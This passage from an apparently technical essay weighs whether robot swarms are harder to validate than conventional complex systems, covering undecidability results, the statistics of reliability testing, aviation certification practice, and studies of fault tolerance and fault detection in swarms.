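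The theorem covers all numbers of agents at once. For any fixed number of agents with finitely many states each, an exhaustive search can settle the question, given enough computing time. The proof also relies on agents having identities or fixed places in a line. Esparza describes some kinds of anonymous crowd for which an algorithm exists, though it is sometimes far too slow to use.

Ordinary software is in the same position. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly answer a given question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem covers programs with no agents in them, provided that their variables can grow without limit. In the theorem about agents, the number of agents is unlimited instead. A real controller has finite memory and a real swarm has finitely many robots, so both theorems describe idealised versions of the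 systems that engineers build.

Edmonds and Bryson prove two related results, which cover design as well as checking. For every n, there is a program that correctly states whether each of the first n programs halts on each of the first n inputs, because it only needs a table of n² yes-or-no entries. Its specification is also easy to write. Yet no procedure can produce the right table from the specification for every n, since that would solve the halting problem. Nor can any procedure check an arbitrary program against an arbitrary specification. If one could, we could find the right table by generating every possible table, 512 of them for n = 3, and checking each until one passed.

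They also show that using very simple agents does not avoid undecidability. In their example, each agent holds a whole number that goes up by one at every time step. An agent can give units to others, and it chooses its next plan by testing whether some agent's number is zero. Groups of such agents can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, so most general questions about them are undecidable.

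Edmonds and Bryson's theorems apply to any specification language that can express basic arithmetic, so they are no more an objection to swarms than to payroll systems or aircraft controls. Engineers still prove individual programs correct by choosing designs that are easy to reason about, and a swarm designer can do the same.

### Experiment in place of proof

Edmonds and Bryson conclude that formal design is insufficient for complex multi-agent systems and that experiment is necessary, which is a milder conclusion than their theorems might suggest. In their view, a design supplies only a hypothesis about how the system will behave. It is the sensible hypothesis to test first, but for a complex system it is likely to be wrong.

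Edmonds and Bryson propose that any code meant for reuse should come with a set of testable claims about its behaviour. Developers would record, for each claim, the ranges of settings tested so far, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Other developers could add tests or try to refute the claims, and would avoid relying on the code outside the tested ranges. Edmonds and Bryson believe that this offers "the real possibility of reliable software systems", so their work gives little support to the view that emergent behaviour can never be dependable.

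They may also underrate proof. In *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS*, Dignum and Sonenberg reply to a related article by Edmonds. They call some of its claims exaggerated and point to successes of logic-based methods. Li and Smith's refinement is a small example of what experiment might have missed, because a simulation that always began with one robot in place would never have exposed the deadlock.

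### Abrupt changes with number and density

Experiments work best when a system behaves similarly at the tested settings and at settings between and beyond them, but swarms may not behave this way. When the Bristol swarm had to pass obstacles on the way to its beacon, changing β by one or adding robots often turned success into failure.

A simple calculation shows how misleading a test can be. Suppose someone scatters n robots at random over a wide area, so that each has on average k others within radio range. The chance that a particular robot has none in range is about e⁻ᵏ, so about n × e⁻ᵏ robots will be cut off.

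When k is 7, about nine in ten tests with 100 robots will have no isolated robot. If the swarm grows to 10,000 at the same density, about nine robots will typically be isolated, and a deployment with none will be extremely rare. Density matters as much as swarm size. With 1,000 robots, roughly one deployment in 22 will have an isolated robot when k is 10, but about seven robots will typically be isolated when k is 5.

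Engineers can avoid this danger by raising k by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n, which, by the same formula, keeps the expected number of isolated robots constant. Understanding why the behaviour changes lets them extrapolate to larger swarms, which they could not do from the results for 100 robots alone. Real swarms are harder to analyse because their robots move and react to one another, and often nobody has a formula. Without one, Edmonds and Bryson's advice to stay within the tested range is sound.

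But a swarm can leave that range by itself. Robots break down, which changes their number, and they bunch up or spread out, which changes their density. Some conventional systems also face changing conditions, such as surges of demand on telephone networks and websites, but the designers of a signalling network decide how many signals it has and where they stand. Swarm designers therefore have to test across every number and density the swarm could reach in operation, including those that result from failures.

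### Impossible, or only difficult

The undecidability theorems are the only part of the objection that proves anything impossible, and they rule out only a procedure that works for every system. They also apply to conventional software, and engineers can still prove properties of a particular swarm of 20 robots. Irreducibility, where it can be established, rules out a faster way to predict every detail, but validation seldom requires predicting every detail. All engineers have to deal with incomplete hazard lists and with the possibility that correct parts will combine into a faulty whole, as Lee's deadlock showed.

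Two difficulties are more serious for swarms than for conventional systems. Reviewers cannot find the main required behaviour in the code, so there may be nothing to apply refinement to, and a swarm in operation can reach numbers and densities that nobody tested. Neither makes validation impossible, but the first deprives engineers of some of their most easily obtained evidence, which comes from reading code and checking components one at a time. How much this loss matters depends on how useful such evidence is for validating a conventional complex system.

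## The counter-argument that conventional complex systems are no easier to validate

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini's 2005 claim compares swarms with conventional complex systems, so it depends on how well engineers can validate both. It starts from the fact that nobody can test a large conventional system completely. Engineers approve such systems on the basis of analysis, disciplined design and limited testing. Winfield and colleagues argued that the same combination suits swarms, provided that engineers apply it to both the single robot and the whole swarm. In their follow-up paper on safety-critical uses, they added that the design, analysis and testing of swarms should be at least as demanding as for today's complex distributed systems.

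Validating a single robot is familiar work. A Bristol robot is a simple machine, so engineers can specify it, review its code and test it on a bench. Harper and Winfield also developed a way to design individual robots that are provably stable, using an idea from the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The engineer looks for a quantity that keeps falling until the robot reaches its intended state, as a marble loses energy until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. If such a quantity exists, the robot has to settle in that state. For the swarm, engineers have to specify the collective behaviour, search for hazards, and find out by mathematics, simulation or trials whether the robots' rules produce it.

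Some features of swarms should make them easier to validate. The robots are simple and identical, which kept the Bristol failure table short. A swarm also has spare robots, although whether that makes it more dependable is a separate question.

A swarm can also fail because the rule its robots follow does not produce the specified behaviour. Winfield and colleagues wrote that a systematic error in the swarm as a whole can only be an error in the specification of its behaviour, because that behaviour has no physical embodiment of its own. The alpha rule is a counterexample, because it can split a swarm even though the specification is sound. Much of the work of validating a swarm is checking whether the robots' rule leads to the behaviour specified for the whole.

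Winfield and colleagues were making a claim about what is possible in principle, and they conceded in the 2005 paper that this work had hardly begun. They acknowledged that no tool then existed to show that a swarm has no undesired behaviour, and that finding the right local rules was more a matter of discovery than of design. They concluded that many of the necessary tools were missing and that dependable swarms were still some way off.

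### How long a failure-free test would have to run

The premise that nobody can test a conventional system completely has a precise statistical form. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e⁻ʳᵗ. Engineers who want to show that the true rate is below r can run the system for t hours and accept it only if it never fails. A system with a rate of exactly r would pass with probability e⁻ʳᵗ, and a worse one would pass less often. For a confidence of C, the engineers choose t so that this probability equals 1 − C:

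e⁻ʳᵗ = 1 − C, and therefore t = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, which gives the following test times:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Years, testing one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million | 5,250 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

The last row shows the usual target for failures that would destroy an airliner. Lowering the confidence to 95% would still require a test of about 3 billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has the same two figures for its strictest level.

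The target is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the obvious ways to avoid impractically long tests, including testing many copies of a system at once. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

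Another way is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

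Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. The high reliability estimates for such systems assume that the versions fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

They did find an exception for systems that receive only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the target in about 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and would not cover a swarm, whose robots react to one another continually.

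According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be more confident, the observer must have had good reason to trust the system before the test began. A developer's past successes provide some reason, but not much. If all of n earlier projects met their target and the observer knows nothing else, the estimated chance that the next will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the estimated chance of a miss is still one in twelve.

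All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, which Daniels and Tudor think makes them too optimistic. A program with a counter that overflows can work 65,535 times in a row and then fail on the next run. One that mishandles leap days could run for 35,040 hours, nearly four years, before it failed on 29 February. Defenders of the statistics reply that nobody knows when a program will meet an input that triggers a fault, so failures are random for practical purposes. That is reasonable for many programs but doubtful for a swarm that has been losing robots, because its failure rate may rise as it shrinks.

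Swarms also accumulate test time slowly. The behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so 50 robots running together for an hour provide one hour of evidence about it, not 50. Testing 10,000 such swarms at once would take half a million robots.

Conventional software also benefits from faster simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that fast computers now make very long tests on emulators feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is trustworthy. This doubt is greater for a swarm, because the simulation has to reproduce how every robot's sensors affect every other's, which the Bristol simulation failed to do.

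### What aviation authorities accept instead

Airliners depend on software that nobody can test to the required level, so aviation authorities accept other kinds of evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the numerical target in its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition that would kill several people must have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. If the failure would come from parts wearing out or breaking, engineers can estimate this probability from the parts' failure rates.

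The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing for mistakes in requirements, design and programming may be impossible, because nobody can determine every state of a system and of the other systems connected to it. Even where exhaustive testing is possible, it may take too many tests. Manufacturers may then use "development assurance", which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be.

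The FAA points manufacturers to industry standards for the details. In a mailing-list post, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, the Airbus engineer Grazebrook (2025) explains that one of these standards, ARP4754B, covers the aircraft's systems and leads into another, DO-178C, which covers the software. Developers who follow DO-178C document their requirements, trace them to the code and measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

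In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B, the previous edition, for the most critical software and 65 for the next level down. The target failure probabilities are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ respectively. The higher level also requires independent checks for more of the objectives. Rushby asks how the number of objectives is related to the probability of failure.

According to Daniels and Tudor, RTCA, the industry body that publishes DO-178C, warns that developing software to a given level does not establish a failure rate for that software. RTCA also offers no guidance on the published methods for predicting reliability from development data, because it found none "in which confidence can be placed".

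Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain how reviews and traceability could still support a claim about failures. Assessors do not expect to find faults at this stage, and finding any would make them doubt the whole development process. When they find none, they become more confident that faults are rare, and infer that failures will be rare too. DO-178C leaves its version of this argument implicit, and an FAA report describes a NASA project to write it out in full.

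Conventional validation is weak at establishing how much confidence each activity deserves. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

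According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators' guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection.

The premise about testing therefore holds where the targets are strictest. But for a target of one failure in 1,000 hours, half a year of testing is enough, and developers of a conventional system can do that.

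### Failures through interaction in conventional systems

The 2005 argument also depends on harmful emergent behaviour occurring outside swarms. Lee's deadlock is one such case, and computer scientists have documented many others. In his 2006 paper on emergent misbehaviour, Jeffrey Mogul sorted cases from ordinary computer systems into several kinds. Besides deadlock, they include thrashing (where a machine spends its time switching between tasks instead of doing them) and unwanted synchronisation (where machines that should act at different times start acting at the same time). Mogul listed decentralised control among the causes, but he also listed unexpected sharing of resources, which can happen in any design.

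*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a related pattern, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own reactions keep it there after the disturbance ends. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. Its clients resend any request that goes unanswered for a second. After a short network fault, the clients are sending every request twice, so the database faces 560 requests a second, falls behind, and causes the clients to keep resending. The overload lasts until new requests drop below 150 a second or somebody turns off the resending, even though every component is doing what its designer intended. At 140 requests a second, the same fault would not have caused a lasting overload. Conventional systems can therefore change abruptly with load, much as swarms can with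 number and density.

Amazon's cloud service had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, it began in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. One program draws up plans listing the current addresses, and three others, which run independently of one another as a safeguard, carry them out.

One of the three programs was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another program had applied a much newer one. The old plan overwrote the new one. The faster program then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that none of the programs could repair, so engineers had to do it.

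DynamoDB was working again within about three hours, but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers was not. It relied on DynamoDB to maintain its leases on those servers, and many of the leases had lapsed. When it tried to renew them all, the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created more work. Engineers stopped this cycle by limiting incoming work and restarting machines.

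Comparable failures have also occurred in certified aircraft, so they are not limited to systems like cloud services, which developers change constantly and no regulator certifies as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Daniels and Tudor list accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway, partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The software was waiting for both main landing gear legs to register the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software responded to a failed sensor by pushing the nose down, as its requirements specified. In each case the danger came from the combination of software, machine and circumstances, as it did when the Bristol robots dazzled one another.

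Top-down design does not prevent emergent failures, but these cases do not show that such failures are as common in conventional systems as in swarms. Nobody has made the counts needed to compare the two.

### What conventional systems have that swarms lack

Traceability is the advantage that aviation standards use most, because it lets reviewers find mistakes by reading. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which organisers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Unaided reviewers found all 48, as did people using two software tools. One tool, made by Tudor's company, also found a 49th error that nobody had planted.

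Engineers cannot tell from a robot's program whether the swarm will behave as required, but traceability has limits in conventional systems too. Traceability shows that software meets its requirements, but in the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents the requirements themselves were wrong.

Isolation may be a bigger advantage. Littlewood and Strigini advise designers to keep the interactions among parts simple and well understood, for instance by putting different functions on separate hardware. The FAA similarly recommends isolating components so that one component's failure does not cause another's. Swarm designers cannot follow this advice fully, because the behaviour they want arises from many interactions at once.

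Conventional systems are losing some of this advantage. Littlewood and Strigini were already worried in 1993 about plans to move all of an aircraft's software onto a few large computers. In its current guidance, the FAA notes a concern that methods suited to simple, conventional systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones.

That guidance defines a system as conventional if its function, technology and intended use closely resemble those of approved systems already in common use. Winfield and colleagues used the word differently, but swarms also lack the service record that this definition implies. According to an FAA report, DO-178C lets developers offer such a record as an alternative way of meeting some of its objectives.

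Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B that failed to implement its requirements. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini had feared.

Even so, the record falls short of what the formula requires. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet calculation implies about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year. At that rate, 27,012 jets fly some 90 million hours a year and would need about 50 years to reach 4.6 billion. Those hours are also spread over many programs and versions, whereas the formula applies to one unchanged program. The record is therefore good evidence for the industry's software development methods but weaker evidence for any new program they produce.

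It is also hard to know when experience carries over. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5, which flew differently. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two software products are. They cite the Bell telephone network in the United States as a system with a very good record, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990. In that outage, switches recovering from a fault sent messages that made their neighbours reset in turn.

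Swarms have almost no comparable records, since few have left the laboratory. This is a disadvantage today but not a permanent one, because every conventional technology was once new. When regulators certified the A320, airliners that depended on digital flight controls had no long record.

### Three meanings of "no harder"

Winfield and colleagues' claim that swarms should be no more difficult to validate than conventional complex systems could mean that the same methods apply to both, that reaching a given level of confidence takes the same effort for both, or that engineers can reach the same level of confidence in both.

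The counter-argument is largely true if it means that the same methods apply. Engineers can write specifications, analyse hazards, review code and run trials for a swarm as they do for a railway signalling network. The main exception is tracing a requirement to the code that meets it. But a method that applies can still produce little useful evidence, as testing one robot at a time does for the alpha rule.

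The claim about equal effort is much more doubtful. Nobody has published a comparison of the effort needed to reach a given level of confidence in a swarm and in a conventional system that does the same job. The conventional system's developers would start with traceable requirements, isolated parts, established standards and often a service record. The swarm's developers would save effort because one analysis covers every robot. But finding the rules would probably take more effort than this saved, since developers would have to try rules that may not work and gather fresh evidence about the whole swarm for each new rule. Winfield and colleagues' own concessions suggest that equal effort was not achievable in 2005.

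Equal confidence seems attainable for modest targets. To show with 99% confidence that a swarm fails less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would have to run ten swarms for about 19 days without a failure. They would need to test in realistic conditions and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. That can be difficult because, as Winfield and colleagues note, it is often hard to say when a swarm has completed its task, and researchers tend to define completion statistically. The physical Bristol swarm typically broke up after two minutes, far short of this target, but a better swarm could in principle meet it.

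Testing cannot provide enough confidence in either kind of system to meet the strictest targets. Aviation partly makes up for this with its development standards and track record, but swarm engineers have no equivalent yet.

Swarms and conventional systems may also vary too much for a single answer to cover them all. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to claim that the same limits apply to every system. They contrasted nuclear protection systems, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, with the vast layered systems that control air traffic. A small swarm with one well-understood rule could well be easier to validate than an air traffic control system but harder than a simple nuclear protection system.

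Even if swarms were no harder to validate than conventional systems, that would not show that swarms are dependable. If Butler and Finelli are right, nobody can establish by testing that flight software meets its reliability target, and a swarm that was as hard to validate would have the same problem. An engineer could accept the whole 2005 argument and still conclude that neither system should be the only thing preventing a fault from causing a fatal accident.

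Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that the software does not need such extreme dependability. For a swarm that contains oil spills, this could mean placing an ordinary floating barrier outside the ring of robots. The developers would then only need to show that the ring rarely breaks, which they could do by testing.

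## Whether redundancy makes swarms more dependable

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini counted spare robots among the advantages of swarms. Designers of conventional distributed systems have to work hard to make them tolerate faults, but Winfield and colleagues wrote in their follow-up paper on safety-critical uses that fault tolerance "comes for free" in a swarm. According to *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, the roboticist Erol Şahin also listed robustness as a property that swarms should inherently possess.

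Spare robots can help against random faults but not against design errors, such as the infrared interference in the Bristol trials. The Bristol group used ordinary reliability methods to investigate what happens when a few robots break.

### What one broken robot does to the rest

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, worked through the Bristol failure table fault by fault:

| Fault in one robot | Staying together; keeping the radio network connected | Moving to the object; getting round obstacles; enclosing the object |
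|---|---|---|
| Motors | No effect | Robot anchors the swarm |
| Radio | Robot wanders off | Robot wanders off |
| Avoidance sensors | No effect | No effect on moving to the object, but the robot may hit obstacles or the object itself |
| Object sensor | No effect | No effect |
| Control system | Robot wanders off | At worst, robot anchors the swarm |
| Everything | No effect | No effect |

Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 have no effect, 9 have a minor effect, and 6 have a serious effect, in which the broken robot anchors the swarm.

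The rule that keeps the swarm together also causes anchoring. A robot with dead motors and a working radio keeps broadcasting, so its neighbours still treat it as part of the swarm and may turn back when they lose contact with it. This partial failure can stop the swarm from moving. A complete failure is nearly harmless to the swarm, because the robot sends nothing and the others drop it from their lists of neighbours and steer round it as an obstacle.

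The count of 15 harmless combinations is a poor guide to how often a swarm will fail, because some faults are more likely than others. Winfield and Nembrini thought the motor drive was probably a robot's least reliable part, so motor failure, the most serious fault, may also be the most common. The table also applies only when few robots have failed, which they conservatively took to mean under 5% of the swarm. In a swarm of 20 or fewer, one failed robot is already at least 5%.

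### A model in which three robots are best

Winfield and Nembrini rejected a model in which a swarm succeeds as long as one robot works, because a lone robot cannot find its way to the beacon. In that model, if each robot fails independently with probability p, a swarm of N robots fails with probability pᴺ. Ten robots that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion missions.

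They proposed another that separates two kinds of failure. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot has dead motors but a live radio, and p₆ the probability that it is completely dead. The reliability of the swarm, R, is the probability that it contains no anchor and at least one working robot:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no robot is an anchor. The second takes away the case where there is no anchor because every robot is dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the formula gives:

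| Robots | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8990 |
| 2 | 0.9880 |
| 3 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 0.9959 |
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |

The peak is at about 3.4 robots. At that size, there is almost no risk that every robot is dead, and each further robot mainly adds another possible anchor.

Winfield and Nembrini rightly attached "a clear health warning" to this result. The formula still counts a swarm with one working robot as a success, which is what they objected to in the simpler model. If the swarm needs at least five working robots, as the Bristol group later found for a similar design, the same probabilities give a best size of nine. The formula also assumes that every anchor makes the swarm fail, although in some simulations attraction to the beacon overcame an anchor.

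The example's figures are also doubtful. They make complete failure a hundred times as likely as motor failure, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the motor drive is the weakest part. Swapping the two figures makes a single robot more reliable than any larger swarm. The best size therefore depends heavily on guesses, but if any one robot can stop the swarm, adding robots must eventually make it less reliable, whatever the exact figures.

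### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. Their swarm also had to stay together and move to a beacon, but it used infrared light instead of radio.

Under their omega rule, each robot tracks the time since it last had to avoid anything. If that time exceeds a threshold, ω, set at 2.5 seconds, the robot has probably strayed from the others, so it turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. It estimates the centre using a ring of infrared sensors, which detect the light that the other robots flash 80 times a second. The e-pucks' bodies are transparent, so each robot needed an opaque skirt to stop infrared light from shining through its body.

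Robots lit by the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded robots do. This difference moves the whole swarm towards the beacon, although no robot can detect the beacon's direction. This movement appeared only with five or more robots, and a swarm of ten covered about 12 centimetres a minute.

Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately disabled one or two robots during a run and measured what they called the self-repair time. This is how long it took for the last of the moving robots to get clear of the broken ones. The baseline is the time the swarm would have needed to leave a robot behind if the failure had not slowed it down. They did ten runs of each case:

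| Case | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s | not given |

One robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One robot that lost only its motors delayed it by about nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of the 10 runs. The mean self-repair time of 1,279 seconds presumably leaves out the other four runs, since a swarm that never gets free has no self-repair time. Even in the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

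### Why a larger swarm takes longer to recover

To estimate how reliability changes over time, Bjerknes and Winfield used a k-out-of-N model, a standard tool for systems that work as long as at least k of their N parts do. Suppose robots fail independently and at random, after M hours on average. The probability that a given robot is still working after t hours is p = e^(−t/M), and the probability that at least k of them are is:

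P = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i working robots out of N. With ten robots, k = 5 and M = 8 hours, reliability is above 0.99 after 100 minutes but falls to 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.71 after 300.

The eight-hour figure came from two years of failure records for 13 robots from three manufacturers, none of them e-pucks. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) cited figures of 6 to 20 hours for search-and-rescue and military robots in the field.

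This calculation leaves out anchoring. A robot with dead motors holds the swarm back for a while, and other robots may fail before it gets away. How long that takes depends on the size of the swarm:

- The swarm's speed is proportional to 1/√N, so larger swarms are slower.
- Its diameter is proportional to √N.
- A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave the robot behind.

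The recovery time is the distance divided by the speed. It is proportional to the number of robots, N, so a swarm twice the size takes twice as long to recover. Ten robots took 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

Bjerknes and Winfield also changed k to 0.9N. They assumed that a swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, because ten robots had always recovered from one partial failure but not always from two. Reliability now means the probability that at least k robots keep working for the time one self-repair takes.

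For a swarm of 40, self-repair takes 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, or 0.977 hours. If robots last 8 hours on average, each gets through that period with probability e^(−0.977/8) = 0.885. At least 36 of the 40 have to do so, and the formula puts the probability of that at 0.51. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Reliability, 8 hours between failures | Reliability, 24 hours between failures |
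|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 0.005 | 0.83 |

Reliability collapses as the swarm grows because the number of failures rises faster than the number the swarm can tolerate. Doubling the swarm's size puts twice as many robots at risk for twice as long, so about four times as many fail during one self-repair, but the swarm can tolerate only twice as many failures. At 8 hours between failures, expected failures overtake the tolerable number at about 33 robots.

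Robots that fail less often are therefore more useful than extra robots. According to Bjerknes and Winfield, increasing the time between failures from 8 to 24 hours raises the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. They call this a four-fold increase in the time between failures, but it is three-fold.

The 0.51 figure is a projection from ten robots following one rule, and nobody ran the trial with 40. Larger swarms might tolerate more or less than 10% of their robots failing. The model also treats every failure as the anchoring kind, although some robots would fail completely and do almost no harm. With only ten runs per case, 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%.

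Bjerknes and Winfield reply that one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. They are right, and their measurements with ten robots provide that counterexample even without the projection. They apply the k-out-of-N approach only to swarms that depend on teamwork. Losing a few robots matters less if any robot can do the job alone.

### Giving the swarm an immune system

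Winfield and Nembrini suggested that robots should identify partially failed neighbours and isolate them. Bjerknes and Winfield later proposed that large self-organising systems in general may need an immune response to deal with failed or rogue members.

Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried this on ten simulated robots that followed the omega rule. The fault was a battery too low to turn the wheels but still able to power a signal light. In a check on four physical e-pucks, the lights kept working for 26 to 30 minutes after the wheels stopped.

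Without any remedy, the simulated swarm reached the beacon with one or two faulty robots but stopped short with three. Having the nearest healthy robot share its charge with each faulty one drained the donors. When three donors went to each faulty robot, they got in one another's way.

The method that worked imitates granulomas, the clusters of immune cells that wall off an infection. A faulty robot signals how much energy it needs, and only enough neighbours to supply it come to help. The faulty robot and its donors then show a green light, so the other robots treat them as obstacles and carry on. With this method, the swarm reached the beacon even when five of its ten robots had failed.

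This directly addresses anchoring, but only in an easy case, because the faulty robots report their own fault and recharging fixes it. A robot with a jammed wheel may not detect the fault, and recharging would not fix it. The simulation may also have understated the effect of faults, since two faulty robots never stopped the simulated swarm but stopped the physical one in four out of ten runs.

### Finding faults that robots do not report

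A common way to detect faults in a swarm is for robots to compare one another's behaviour and treat the odd one out as faulty. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) applies this to gradual wear, such as dust building up in a motor. Each simulated robot records short samples of its speed, turning and power use. A sample's score rises if the robot keeps behaving that way and falls if other robots behave that way too. When the score passes a threshold, the robot counts as faulty and returns to base for repair.

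In a task where robots collected items and brought them home, swarms using this method gathered 70% to 97% as much as swarms with an ideal fault detector. But the method needs at least five robots to compare. It also became less accurate when six or more robots out of ten were wearing out together, because worn behaviour looked normal and healthy robots could look abnormal. A shared cause of failure, such as salt water getting into every motor, would reduce accuracy in the same way.

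*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) used this detector to compare two ways of dealing with a worn robot. Under predictive maintenance, the robot drives back to base while it still can. Under the reactive approach, it shuts down wherever it is and a replacement sets out from the base. Robots under predictive maintenance gathered more in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 64% to 950%. They gathered less when five robots had to stay within range of one another in an open arena, but five were too few for that task anyway.

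Much of those large gains came from the detector shutting robots down earlier than was best for the reactive approach. When O'Keeffe gave the reactive approach an ideal detector set to its best threshold, predictive maintenance performed between 16% worse and 50% better across the same ten comparisons.

In these simulations, completely dead robots could also cause harm. They blocked corridors, in some runs completely. Even in the open they tended to form clusters, because working robots spent longer near an obstacle and so were more likely to fail beside it. Sending out replacements eventually added more dead robots.

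Some faults are harder to catch because they come and go. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which robots in a formation receive position data by two routes and switch to the backup when the two disagree. In a simulation of 200 robots with a 10% chance of a fault each second, the entire formation broke down within 25 seconds without the method, but nearly every robot kept its place with it. When the chance of a fault was raised to 35% for 20 seconds, about half the robots were lost.

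To get this protection, Oğuz and colleagues arranged the robots in a hierarchy under a leader. They assumed that the leader had no faults and that every robot had at least one fault-free route to it. The swarm can choose a new leader, so the hierarchy need not create a permanent single point of failure, but the robots no longer follow purely local rules.

Robots that send false information are harder still. Winfield and colleagues had suggested that swarms might tolerate members that work against them. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes a swarm that votes out harmful members and keeps its records on a shared ledger. In one experiment, new robots kept arriving, each with a 50% chance of being harmful. The swarm nearly tripled in size, then shrank as it removed robots, many of them honest. It removed honest robots partly because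 it treats estimates close to its average as possible collusion, and honest robots' estimates also converge. In a takeover attempt, numbers fell similarly in demonstrations with physical robots and in matching simulations.

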